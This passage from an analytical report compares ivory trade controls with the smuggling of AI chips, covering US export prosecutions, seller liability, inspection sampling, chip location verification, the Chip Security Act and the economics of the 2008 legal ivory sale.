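Kitade and Nishino recommended compulsory registration of every privately held tusk within a set period, such as a year, after which the register would close permanently. Officials would then mark each tusk to make it traceable, and allow trade only for a limited time through approved dealers. Leaving a register open lets in newly smuggled tusks indefinitely, but closing it can still reward people who hoarded before the deadline, as the 1986 register did. In 2019 Japan began requiring radiocarbon dating for registration, which gives officials evidence from the tusk itself to check the owner's story against.

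### Two American chip cases

Whether an American exporter needs a licence for an AI chip depends on what the chip is, where it is going, who will use it and what for. The exporter or a shipping agent must file an electronic declaration with the government for any export worth $2,500 or more, and lying in the declaration is a crime. A smuggler can therefore lie about the buyer, the destination or the contents of the box.

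Prosecutors in Houston describe all three kinds of lie in their Operation Gatekeeper investigation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors say that he and his company received more than $50 million in transfers from China and that he falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the US attorney called Hao Global a shell company with virtually no assets. The court set Hsu's sentencing for February 2026, with a maximum of ten years in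 prison. In a separate California case, a federal court sentenced a man to one year and one day, according to *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026).

The relabelling is alleged in related charges against two other men, who have not been convicted on the public record described here. In a sworn *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), BIS special agent Tyler Fox set out the allegations against one of them, the head of a Virginia technology company with a parent in Beijing. The group allegedly bought chips through straw purchasers, people or companies that buy for a hidden customer. It told suppliers that the chips were for customers in the United States, or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand that needed no licence. Workers at American warehouses allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones for "SANDKYAN", which investigators believe is an invented company. The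 export declarations described the chips as "adapters", "adapter modules" or "contactor controllers".

Ivory smugglers also declare their cargo as something else. In 2002 Singapore seized more than 7 tonnes of ivory from Malawi that the shippers had declared as marble sculptures, and in 2013 it seized almost two tonnes from Kenya declared as waste paper. A customs officer who opens a crate of "marble" will recognise a tusk, but would need to know what an H200 looks like to spot one in a box labelled as SANDKYAN adapters.

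In May 2025 an undercover agent watched workers change the labels in a New Jersey warehouse, and BIS then took the chips away. Fox alleges that the intended recipients thought the agent had stolen the chips and offered $1 million for their return, but insisted on inspecting them before paying, evidently because they did not trust the labels. Six inspectors came about two weeks later, at least four of them employees of the Virginia company. For another batch, the head of that company allegedly told an employee to leave the false labels off because they might arouse suspicion, and the employee just removed the Nvidia labels.

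The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) alleges that the four defendants in the Tampa case used Janford Realtor, a Florida company that two of them owned, to buy Nvidia chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Despite its name, Janford never took part in a real estate transaction. Prosecutors say that the group exported 400 A100 chips between October 2024 and January 2025, and that investigators stopped two further exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and another of 50 H200s. The defendants allegedly drew up fake contracts and received more than $3.89 million from China.

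The Tampa charges were still allegations when EconoTimes published *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* in December 2026. By then, five federal prosecutions with 14 defendants had produced guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

### What a seller has to know

A shell company helps smugglers by separating the original seller from the export. Fox describes a Houston company, whose dealings match Hao Global's, that bought at least $60 million worth of chips from a large American technology company. A sale between two American companies inside the United States is not an export, so the seller needs no licence for it. The seller's responsibility for what happens next depends largely on what it knew.

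American export regulations forbid a company to sell or ship a controlled item with "knowledge" that someone has violated the rules, or is about to, in connection with it. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and officials can infer it if a seller consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. BIS publishes a list of warning signs called red flags, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. If a red flag appears, the seller must investigate and hold the sale until it finds an innocent explanation. Otherwise, the seller may generally take the customer's word.

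BIS can fine a company that exports without a required licence even if it made an honest mistake, but a criminal conviction requires proof that it broke the law wilfully. If smugglers buy from a reputable supplier through a shell company that then exports the chips, the strictest liability falls on a firm with nothing to lose.

In the Tampa case, a careful supplier should have asked why a real estate company was ordering supercomputers. But prosecutors allege that the supplier was part of the conspiracy. Fortune (2025) reported that the indictment describes him as the owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia chips. If the allegation is true, the law relied on him to notice a red flag that he had reason to ignore.

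A CITES permit officer must be satisfied that a specimen is legal before issuing a permit, whereas a chip seller may accept an order unless something shows that the buyer is lying. Suppose that an unknown company asks for 200 units and offers a plausible story with no supporting evidence. An officer who follows the treaty must refuse a permit for 200 specimens, but a seller may accept an order for 200 servers.

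People with a duty to check don't always do it properly. Officials can take bribes, and the CITES Secretariat registered Singapore's ivory after asking every member to refuse it. A permit officer also has less to lose than a chip company that faces prosecution and large fines. The knowledge standard works best against established sellers with reputations and assets, and worst against a small distributor that can make more from one diverted order than from years of honest trade.

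One remedy would be to make sellers liable for any later diversion, even if they didn't know about it. That would give Nvidia and the server makers a strong reason to investigate customers, but they cannot control a machine after its third resale, and they would probably stop selling to small or unfamiliar buyers. A narrower rule could require the seller of a large order to confirm that the buyer has a suitable building, enough electricity and a business that needs the machines. Neither Janford nor Hao Global, as prosecutors describe them, would have passed this check easily. A complicit seller could still falsify it, so someone else would have to review at least some of the results.

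### Papers that outlive the goods

Permits, registration cards and end-user statements can all be used to cover more goods than they should. A document controls a particular object only if an inspector can match the two and someone cancels the document when the object is resold, carved or destroyed.

Ivory is usually hard to track by either serial number or weight. Officials can punch a number into a tusk, but a carver cuts the number away. Suppose a dealer has papers for 1,000 kg of tusks and reports that they yielded 800 kg of carvings. If they actually yielded 700 kg, the dealer can make another 100 kg from about 143 kg of poached ivory and sell it under the same papers. To catch this, an auditor would have to know how much ivory was lost as dust.

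Chips should be easier to match to their paperwork than wildlife products, since they aren't carved into new shapes and each has a serial number. But the false papers in the American cases were mainly about people and places. An end-user statement that names a company and a warehouse can be used to support one order or ten, unless someone compares the orders from every supplier with what is in the warehouse. Removing the Nvidia label also removes the visible link between the chips and their paperwork, and prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that smugglers moved serial-number stickers from machine to machine before an inspection.

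An end-user statement should therefore list the serial numbers it covers, and sellers should report those numbers to a shared database that rejects duplicates. This would stop a buyer from using the same data centre to justify orders from several suppliers, and investigators could trace a seized chip to the sale it came from. It would not prove where a server is.

Any such database would have to deal with chips already abroad, some of them smuggled. The 1986 registration shows the risk of treating an entry in a register as proof of legality. Officials could record a chip's serial number and owner without giving the owner any right to resell or move it, so that registration would give them information without raising the chip's value.

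BIS handled a similar question more carefully in its November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". The rule took effect three days after BIS made it public, which left little time to build up exempt arrangements. The firm thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable, so data centre owners may still win in court.

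### When there was no permit to forge

Ivory dealers needed CITES papers for nearly every legal export, but chip smugglers often needed no licence. At the time of the shipments in these cases, sellers could send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand without one. In the Earthmade case, prosecutors allege that a California company sent servers to Malaysia and Singapore with false documents naming permissible users and destinations (Kovar 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). At first glance, lessons about permit fraud seem to offer little where no permit was issued.

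False paperwork was easier for chip smugglers than for ivory traffickers. An ivory trafficker who wants a permit has to deceive or bribe an official, who might refuse or keep a record that later incriminates them both. A chip smuggler only had to name Thailand as the destination on a form. No official had to approve the sale before the goods left, and investigators could test the claim only afterwards, by finding out where the servers had gone.

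Even so, the smuggler depended on a false paper. The closest ivory equivalent is the claim that a piece is old enough to be exempt. The vendors in Singapore made this claim for everything in their shops, and Japanese owners made it to register their tusks. Claims about age and destination both move goods from a category that officials scrutinise to one that they mostly leave alone. The remedies for both are to narrow the exemption or to require evidence for the claim.

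Under the November 2026 rule, sellers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sales to buyers that qualify as companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report them. A smuggler who wants to ship to those countries must now persuade a licensing officer or find an American company to act as the buyer.

The second option matters because prosecutors say that Hao Global and Janford Realtor were American companies set up or used for this kind of purchase. Whether firms like them could qualify depends on how strictly BIS checks ownership and whether it examines the exporters' reports. If it accepts a registered address as enough evidence, smugglers may come to rely on certificates of incorporation from Texas or Florida as their false paperwork. They can also name a country that is not on the list. Taiwan,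 one of the two false destinations that Fox says the New Jersey group used, is not among the five listed.

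## Checking that goods are where the records say

A permit or an end-user statement shows only where goods ought to be, so officials have to inspect the goods to find out where they are. Ivory is a simple test of how well inspection works, because governments own much of the legal stock and keep it in their own storerooms.

### Marked tusks and missing tusks

Countries with wild elephants collect ivory from elephants that die naturally, from those that rangers shoot to protect people, and from seizures. They can rarely sell it abroad, so it piles up. CITES Resolution Conf. 10.10, which contains the parties' main rules on elephant trade, calls on governments to mark every whole tusk, and every cut piece that is at least 20 cm long and weighs at least 1 kg, with metal punches or indelible ink. The mark combines a country code, the year, a serial number and the weight. "KE 00/127/14" means the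 127th tusk that Kenya marked in 2000, weighing 14 kg. Governments must also keep an inventory, report their stocks to the CITES Secretariat by the end of February each year, and explain any significant change.

Ivory has still disappeared from government stores. In February 2012 thieves took 266 pieces, weighing about 1.1 tonnes, from a ministry building in Mozambique's capital. A few months later about 3 tonnes went missing from the Zambian wildlife authority's strongroom near Lusaka, and in 2014 Uganda's wildlife authority found it had lost about 1.3 tonnes. In the Philippines, customs officials lost several tonnes of seized ivory and then gave later seizures to the wildlife bureau for safekeeping. Bryan Christy reported in National Geographic in 2012 that somebody had emptied part of the bureau's storeroom too and left plastic replicas in place of the tusks.

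Marking tusks lets officials identify which one is missing, and an officer who finds it abroad can trace it to the store it came from. But a mark can't stop someone with a key from taking the tusk. The annual report to CITES also depends on the government that owns the store, whose own staff may be the thieves.

Tusks also lose moisture as they age, so auditors cannot detect theft reliably by weight alone. If a 50-tonne store loses 3 per cent of its weight to drying, it will be 1.5 tonnes lighter with every tusk still in place, which is more than the thieves in Mozambique took. Only a count of each tusk against the serial numbers can distinguish drying from theft. Auditors have to handle the tusks during the count, or they may miss plastic ones.

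These thefts were probably a small part of the illegal trade. The losses in Mozambique, Zambia and Uganda total 5.4 tonnes over three years, while the UN estimates that about 100 tonnes reached the market every year. In 2016, Thure Cerling and colleagues reported radiocarbon dates for ivory from 14 large seizures made between 2002 and 2014. About nine-tenths of the samples came from elephants that had died less than three years before the seizure. Old government stocks therefore can't have supplied much of the ivory, though a recently collected tusk could have passed through a government store before it was smuggled out. Some governments have decided that guarding ivory isn't worth the trouble, including Kenya's, which burned 105 tonnes in April 2016.

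### The Supermicro case

Prosecutors in New York describe a trick similar to the plastic tusks but on a much larger scale. In March 2026 they charged three men connected with Supermicro, a Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang ran the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

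The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. The two allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Prosecutors say Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1 allegedly wrote false records so that Supermicro's own staff would approve the orders.

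Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" of them went to China, including at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, between late April and mid-May 2025. The Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May, which may explain the hurry, although BIS dropped it just before that date.

Supermicro's compliance team came to inspect the servers in August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real ones were in China, and the defendants had staged thousands of non-working "dummy" servers in a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. The team recorded 2,107 machines, according to EconoTimes.

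The US Commerce Department sent its own inspector that December. A surveillance recording from 18 December, the day before the visit, allegedly shows Sun and a second broker unpacking some of the same dummies, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacking the machines. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm and answered the inspector's questions.

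Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw, who has left Supermicro's board, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). The allegations against Liaw and Chang remain unproved. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which said in August that none of its current top managers had known of the scheme and that it was helping the investigation.

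If the account is right, the inspectors counted boxes and read stickers, although other evidence was available. A company that has spent billions on computers should be running them, and these were in cartons. There were also too few. Even at $500,000 each, the American price of the newer B300 server in late 2025, $2.5 billion would buy about 5,000 machines, so 2,107 was less than half of what Company-1 had bought. The rest may have been at a second site, but an inspector should have asked to see it. The inspectors could also have checked the electricity supply. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so running 2,107 of them together would take about 21 megawatts, enough for more than 15,000 American homes. A rented warehouse is unlikely to have that supply.

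### A menu of checks

BIS calls a visit or inquiry of this kind an end-use check. It has only a handful of officers in Asia and can't visit many sites, so researchers have looked for checks that need fewer people. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe methods they think governments or companies could adopt within about a year. The table lists the six that concern location.

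| Check | How it works | Effectiveness | Access needed | Who does it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Trace a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse logs | Low | Not invasive | BIS, the exporter or an auditor | Low for a sample; tracing every chip is not feasible |
| On-site inspection | Visit the data centre and compare serial numbers with the records | High | Invasive | BIS or an auditor | High, mostly labour |
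| Remote video inspection | Watch through fixed cameras over a secure link | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only | BIS or an auditor | Lower than a visit |
| Directed video walkthrough | Tell staff on site where to take a camera | Medium | Relatively invasive | BIS or an auditor | Lower than a visit |
| Random return request | Ask for particular chips, by serial number, within 24 to 48 hours | High | Relatively invasive | BIS or an auditor picks; the owner ships | Secure storage and trained staff at US diplomatic posts |
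| Delay-based location check | Time a chip's reply to a server at a known place | High | Not invasive | The chip maker builds it; exporters or users run it | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year |

The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement and did not test the methods. They considered three kinds of opponent: well-funded organisations linked to a state, businesses buying through shell companies, and firms set up mainly to broker forbidden sales. "High" means that all three would find the check hard to evade. A sophisticated opponent could get round a "medium" check, and a moderately resourced one acting alone could defeat a "low" one.

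The paper gives on-site inspection its top rating, even though it also recounts how the Supermicro defendants allegedly staged one. The rating makes sense only if inspectors do more than count machines. Avellar and Grunewald want the company to name its representatives in advance, so that inspectors can check their credentials on arrival. Inspectors would then test that the machines work and examine the stickers for tampering. As a stronger test, the paper suggests switching on a chip and verifying its identity cryptographically. Any one of these steps might have exposed the alleged staging of the December visit.

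Even careful inspections of declared sites give no information about undeclared ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, learned this in Iraq, where its routine inspections of declared facilities missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to combine inspections with everything else it knew about a country. Ivory audits have the same limit, because an auditor can find every listed tusk in the storeroom and still not know about tusks that rangers never listed.

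Grunewald and Avellar would therefore combine the methods, running cheap location checks all the time, using video to follow up anomalies, and reserving visits for the riskiest exports. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reaches a similar design. It scored the options on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and favoured location checks based on timed replies, with physical inspections to follow up leads.

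CSET ranks mail-in chip inspections below timed replies, while Avellar and Grunewald give both the top rating. Avellar and Grunewald call the cost of timed replies low relative to chip makers' profits, whereas CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". The high end of the annual cost estimate, $12.5 million, would buy about 25 B300 servers in the United States, so cost alone is a weak reason to reject the idea.

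### How many chips to check

Inspectors can't look at every chip in a large data centre, but they don't have to. Suppose that a fraction f of the recorded chips has gone, and that inspectors choose n chips at random. Each choice has a probability of 1 − f of falling on a chip that is still there. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is then

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one of them. The size of the fleet hardly matters, so 60 chips will do for a fleet of 2,000 or 200,000. If only 1 per cent are missing, the chance falls to 45 per cent, and inspectors need to sample about 300 chips to reach 95 per cent.

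Each chip to be checked has to be chosen independently. Chips usually sit eight to a server, and a smuggler is likely to take the whole server. An inspector who checks 60 chips in eight neighbouring servers has therefore made only about eight independent choices, and the chance of finding a missing chip drops to about 34 per cent.

The formula also assumes that an inspector recognises a missing chip, which is where the Supermicro inspections allegedly went wrong. If inspectors see through a replica or a copied sticker with probability q, the chance of a find becomes

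1 − (1 − qf)^n

If 5 per cent of the chips are missing and an inspector checks 60, the chance of detecting at least one missing chip depends on q, the probability that checking a missing chip's record exposes its absence. The chance is 78 per cent if q is one half and 26 per cent if q is one tenth. If q is zero, no sample is large enough. In the warehouse that prosecutors describe, almost every server was a dummy. Counting 2,107 of them did not reveal the fraud, but properly examining one would have. An inspector with limited time should test a few machines thoroughly rather than read hundreds of stickers.

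The same arithmetic applies to random return requests. The owner would have to send the selected chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office by a short deadline, so chips that arrive on time were probably already in the country. Late or missing chips would lead to an investigation. Avellar and Grunewald argue that returns would barely disturb a data centre, since operators already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year.

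That comparison holds for big fleets but not for small ones. An owner of 2,000 chips who has to return 60 in a year would remove nearly seven times as many as the nine that fail. For an owner of 100,000 chips, who would replace about 450 anyway, 60 more is a modest addition. Small owners matter because they include shell companies with one warehouse. But such a company is likely to have diverted most of its stock, so a tiny sample can be enough. If half the chips are gone, five requests have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. BIS could start by requesting five chips from every owner and ask for more only when something looks wrong. The paper also suggests that BIS lend owners replacement chips while the requested ones are away.

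### Timing a chip's reply

Unlike a tusk, a modern AI chip can respond to a query, because its maker builds a unique secret key into it. A location check uses that key in four steps.

1. A "landmark" server, whose position the operator knows, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip uses its secret key to sign the number, and returns the signed result.
3. The landmark checks the signature against the maker's records, which identifies the chip that replied.
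4. The landmark stops the clock and converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The fourth step depends on the speed of light in glass, about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 km of distance. A genuine reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark.

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen by a wide margin. Taipei is only about 800 km from Shenzhen, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Taipei would rule out very little. Regulators would need a reply in less than 8 milliseconds to exclude Shenzhen, and in less than about 2.5 to exclude Fuzhou, a Chinese city across the strait. The method is much better at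 telling whether a chip is in China or Malaysia than whether it is in China or Taiwan.

A slow reply is weaker evidence of a chip's location than a fast one, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay. A chip in the next city may take 15 milliseconds to answer if its traffic takes an indirect route. Using several landmarks narrows down the location, since the chip has to lie inside all of their circles, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest putting many of them close to places with a high risk of diversion. Even then, Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Johor, in southern Malaysia, from Shenzhen, but not to tell it from nearby Singapore or to identify a building.

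People can deceive any remote check, including this one. CSET's researchers think the method's limitations have received too little attention, and they value it mainly for generating leads and raising smugglers' costs.

The greatest practical gap is that a chip can't reply until someone installs it, powers it and connects it to a network, so the system can't locate chips in a crate, on a ship or in a warehouse. On the route that prosecutors describe, the servers passed through Taiwan and Southeast Asia in boxes, so there would have been no replies to time before they reached China. But the lack of replies would have been informative. If Supermicro's contract had required every chip to report from Company-1's data centre within, say, 60 days of delivery, the servers diverted in the spring of 2025 would have shown up as overdue around the time of the August audit, without anyone visiting a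 warehouse.

Older chips are another gap. A rudimentary prototype for the H100 suggests that firmware can add at least some existing models to the system, but Nvidia's own version will reportedly start with the newer Blackwell chips. Hundreds of thousands of H100s and H200s are already abroad, and owners who want to hide their chips have no reason to install an update. A new rule will therefore do more for future sales than for chips that smugglers have already moved. The gap should narrow as buyers switch to newer models.

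In other respects, chips suit this kind of control far better than tusks do. A forged label won't help a chip pass a check, because the secret key is inside the chip. Nvidia and a few other firms could put the system into every new product, while ivory marking depends on rangers and storekeepers in dozens of countries. Smuggled chips are also harder to hide than tusks, because buyers usually run thousands of them together in a large building with a heavy power supply.

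### A register of chips

Each of these checks needs a record of where the chip is supposed to be. Licence applications and export filings give BIS the quantities and buyers, but they show cumulative shipments, not which chips are in a building today. BIS's ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Data centres approved in advance under its "validated end user" programme must keep them and report twice a year, so the government has a model for a wider requirement.

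Avellar and Grunewald propose a central BIS register of serial numbers and owners. BIS could use it to draw random samples and compare different companies' claims, and it might reveal patterns of diversion. A complete register would also need reports from resellers outside the United States, whose governments may not cooperate. Nvidia sells partly through server makers and large distributors, which sell to small resellers scattered around the world, so the records would be weakest for chips that have changed hands several times.

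Out-of-date entries would cause trouble even without fraud. Suppose smugglers have diverted 1 per cent of the registered chips, and another 5 per cent of the honest ones have moved legally without anybody updating the register. A perfect location check would flag both groups, and only about one flagged chip in six would be smuggled. Investigators who spend most of their time on clerical errors will soon stop following up flags quickly. CITES stock reports must include written reasons for changes partly because a government may legitimately move ivory between stores.

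CSET proposes making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after repeated resale. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Its researchers prefer that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers, because a chip maker that found its customers diverting chips would have to report its own sales. Officials running Japan's tusk register relied for years on owners' accounts, and a chip register that relied on owners' reports would have the same weakness. Timed replies from the chips would let the register's operator check each entry against physical evidence.

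### The Chip Security Act

Representatives and senators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to turn some of this into law. The bill would make the Commerce Department require security mechanisms on exported advanced AI chips, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

By July lawmakers were moving to add it and two other export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*).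 The next day Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach the bills. Leaders had not yet released the final text, and neither chamber had passed it.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act lets Commerce choose among several mechanisms, including location checks and "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and gives it up to a year after enactment to impose them. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic audits need not be random, and that a company that knows the date can prepare. The Supermicro case supports her, since the alleged relabelling took place the night before the inspection. She also thinks a year is too long, though Commerce could move faster. Under this wording, Commerce could comply with little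 more than scheduled inventories, which would give chips roughly the system that CITES has for tusks, though with better serial numbers.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in the bill, so his recollection alone wouldn't show that tracking is feasible, but the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own product make it hard to argue that it is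 infeasible. The association has a stronger case that the mandates are untested, since nobody has run such a system across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners wanted it to fail. CSET suggests letting companies try different methods for a period before BIS decides which to require.

Customers also worry about privacy and control. They might see a chip that responds to a server in another country as a step towards one that reports on their work, or that a foreign government can switch off. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Foreign buyers with no connection to China may share the worry and prefer a supplier that doesn't check where its chips are.

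A location check needs very little information. The landmark records which chip answered and how long it took, and nothing about the model or data on the chip. At an accuracy of 20 miles, the check reveals less about a data centre than a planning application would. If an independent operator ran the landmarks, the manufacturer wouldn't receive even that. These points answer the objections to a timed reply, but not to software that collects more or a law that goes further. Foster says he will introduce a bill in the new year under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, verified before they could connect. That would let somebody other than the owner decide whether a chip runs, which would make the objection about control much stronger.

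Nvidia has started some location checking on its own. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that let customers monitor their chips and could also indicate which country the chips were in. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the tool at "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, outside the United States. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software uses server data and response delays, and covers more than 100,000 chips.

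The new requirement improves on the opt-in tool, which was unlikely to catch smugglers because they would not opt in. But it applies only to neoclouds, so it would not cover a trading company that claims to be buying for its own offices, and Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date. Its effect on neoclouds will depend on what Nvidia does about chips that never report. If Nvidia refuses further sales to a customer until every missing chip is accounted for, a pass-through company like the one in the Supermicro indictment would struggle to place a second order.

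## Legal sales alongside a ban

Location checks are simplest when a chip model is banned from China entirely, because any reply from Shenzhen is evidence of a crime. Since January 2026, BIS has considered licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case, so some H200s in China are smuggled and others are legal. CITES created a similar mix of legal and illegal ivory when it approved two sales of government ivory during the ban. Economists still disagree about whether the second sale increased poaching.

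### How a legal sale could help or harm

The argument for a legal sale is that a buyer who gets legal ivory no longer needs poached ivory. Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, use supply and demand curves to show how far this can go. In simplified notation, if a government sells QL units legally, the quantity smuggled changes by

ΔQB = −QL × S ÷ (S + D)

Here S is how much more smugglers supply when the price rises by a dollar, and D is how much less buyers want. If S and D are equal, 100 kg of legal ivory displaces only 50 kg of poached ivory, because when some buyers switch to legal ivory, the black-market price falls and attracts other buyers. If smugglers supply the same amount at any price, S is zero and the legal sale displaces no poached ivory.

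A legal sale can also make smuggling easier. Once some ivory is legal, a dealer can pass off poached ivory as part of it, which lowers the risk and cost of selling it. Demand may grow too, if buyers feel less ashamed or afraid of owning ivory, or can't tell which pieces are legal. Hsiang and Sekar point out that the black-market price alone cannot show which effect is strongest:

| Effect of the legal sale | Black-market price | Quantity smuggled |
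|---|---|---|
| Displacement of illegal goods | Falls | Falls |
| Easier concealment | Falls | Rises |
| New demand | Rises | Rises |

A falling price is therefore no proof that a legal sale has worked.

### The sales of 1999 and 2008

Poaching slowed for several years after the 1989 ban but was climbing again by the mid-1990s. Several southern African governments had healthy herds and large ivory stocks. In 1999 CITES let Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe sell about 50 tonnes to Japan, partly as a reward for protecting their elephants. Nobody had collected comparable poaching data before the sale, so nobody could measure its effect. CITES then set up Monitoring the Illegal Killing of Elephants (MIKE), the programme that produces the PIKE figures.

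The second sale took six years to arrange. The parties restricted it to raw ivory of verified legal origin from government stores, which excluded seized tusks. Buying countries had to show that their controls would prevent re-export, and the sellers had to spend the proceeds on elephant conservation and nearby communities. Under a moratorium agreed in 2007, nobody could propose further sales from the four selling countries for nine years.

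Japan already had approval as a buyer. China's application failed in 2007, when the CITES Standing Committee split six to six. CITES officials inspected China's controls in March 2008, and the committee accepted the application that July. At auctions that autumn, China bought 62 tonnes of ivory and Japan bought 45, from Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe. The sales were meant to flood the market and crash the price, according to The Guardian's *Legal ivory sale drove dramatic increase in elephant poaching study shows*.

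The 107 tonnes were too little for that. They equalled about one year of illegal supply at the UN's later estimate, and the Chinese and Japanese governments resold them gradually. If China had released its share evenly over ten years, carvers would have received about 6 tonnes a year. With S and D equal, that would have displaced about 3 of the roughly 100 tonnes of poached ivory supplied each year.

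China tried to keep legal and smuggled ivory apart by requiring a photo identity card for any carving larger than a trinket. But carvings with the same religious motifs look alike in a tiny photograph. Hsiang and Sekar quote the journalist Bryan Christy, who reported that dealers sold the carvings, kept the cards and used them for pieces made from smuggled ivory. Dealers also traded the cards, which, as with the stocks registered in 1986, became more useful to smugglers than the ivory they described.

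### The test for a jump in poaching

Hsiang and Sekar treated the 2008 sale as an experiment. They took 562 annual PIKE figures from 77 sites in 38 African and Asian countries, covering 2003 to 2013, and fitted this equation:

PIKE(i,t) = μ(i) + θt + (θ′t + β) × post(t) + ε(i,t)

μ(i) is a constant for site i, which accounts for lasting differences such as climate or corruption. θ is the trend before the sale, and θ′ is any change in that trend afterwards. The variable post(t) is 0 up to 2007 and 1 from 2008, so β measures the jump in 2008. ε(i,t) is the unexplained remainder.

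They estimated a jump of 0.13, with a standard error of 0.05, from an average PIKE of 0.34. To convert this into a number of poached elephants, they used the other carcasses that patrols found. The average site reported 13.57 natural or lawful deaths in 2007, so a PIKE of 0.34 implies about 7.0 poached elephants. In 2008 it reported 13.09 such deaths, and a PIKE of 0.47 implies about 11.6 poached elephants, or 66 per cent more. The estimated jump in PIKE fell to 0.098 when they added the patchy data from 2002. When they used only two or three years on each side of the sale, the jump stayed about as large but was no longer statistically significant.

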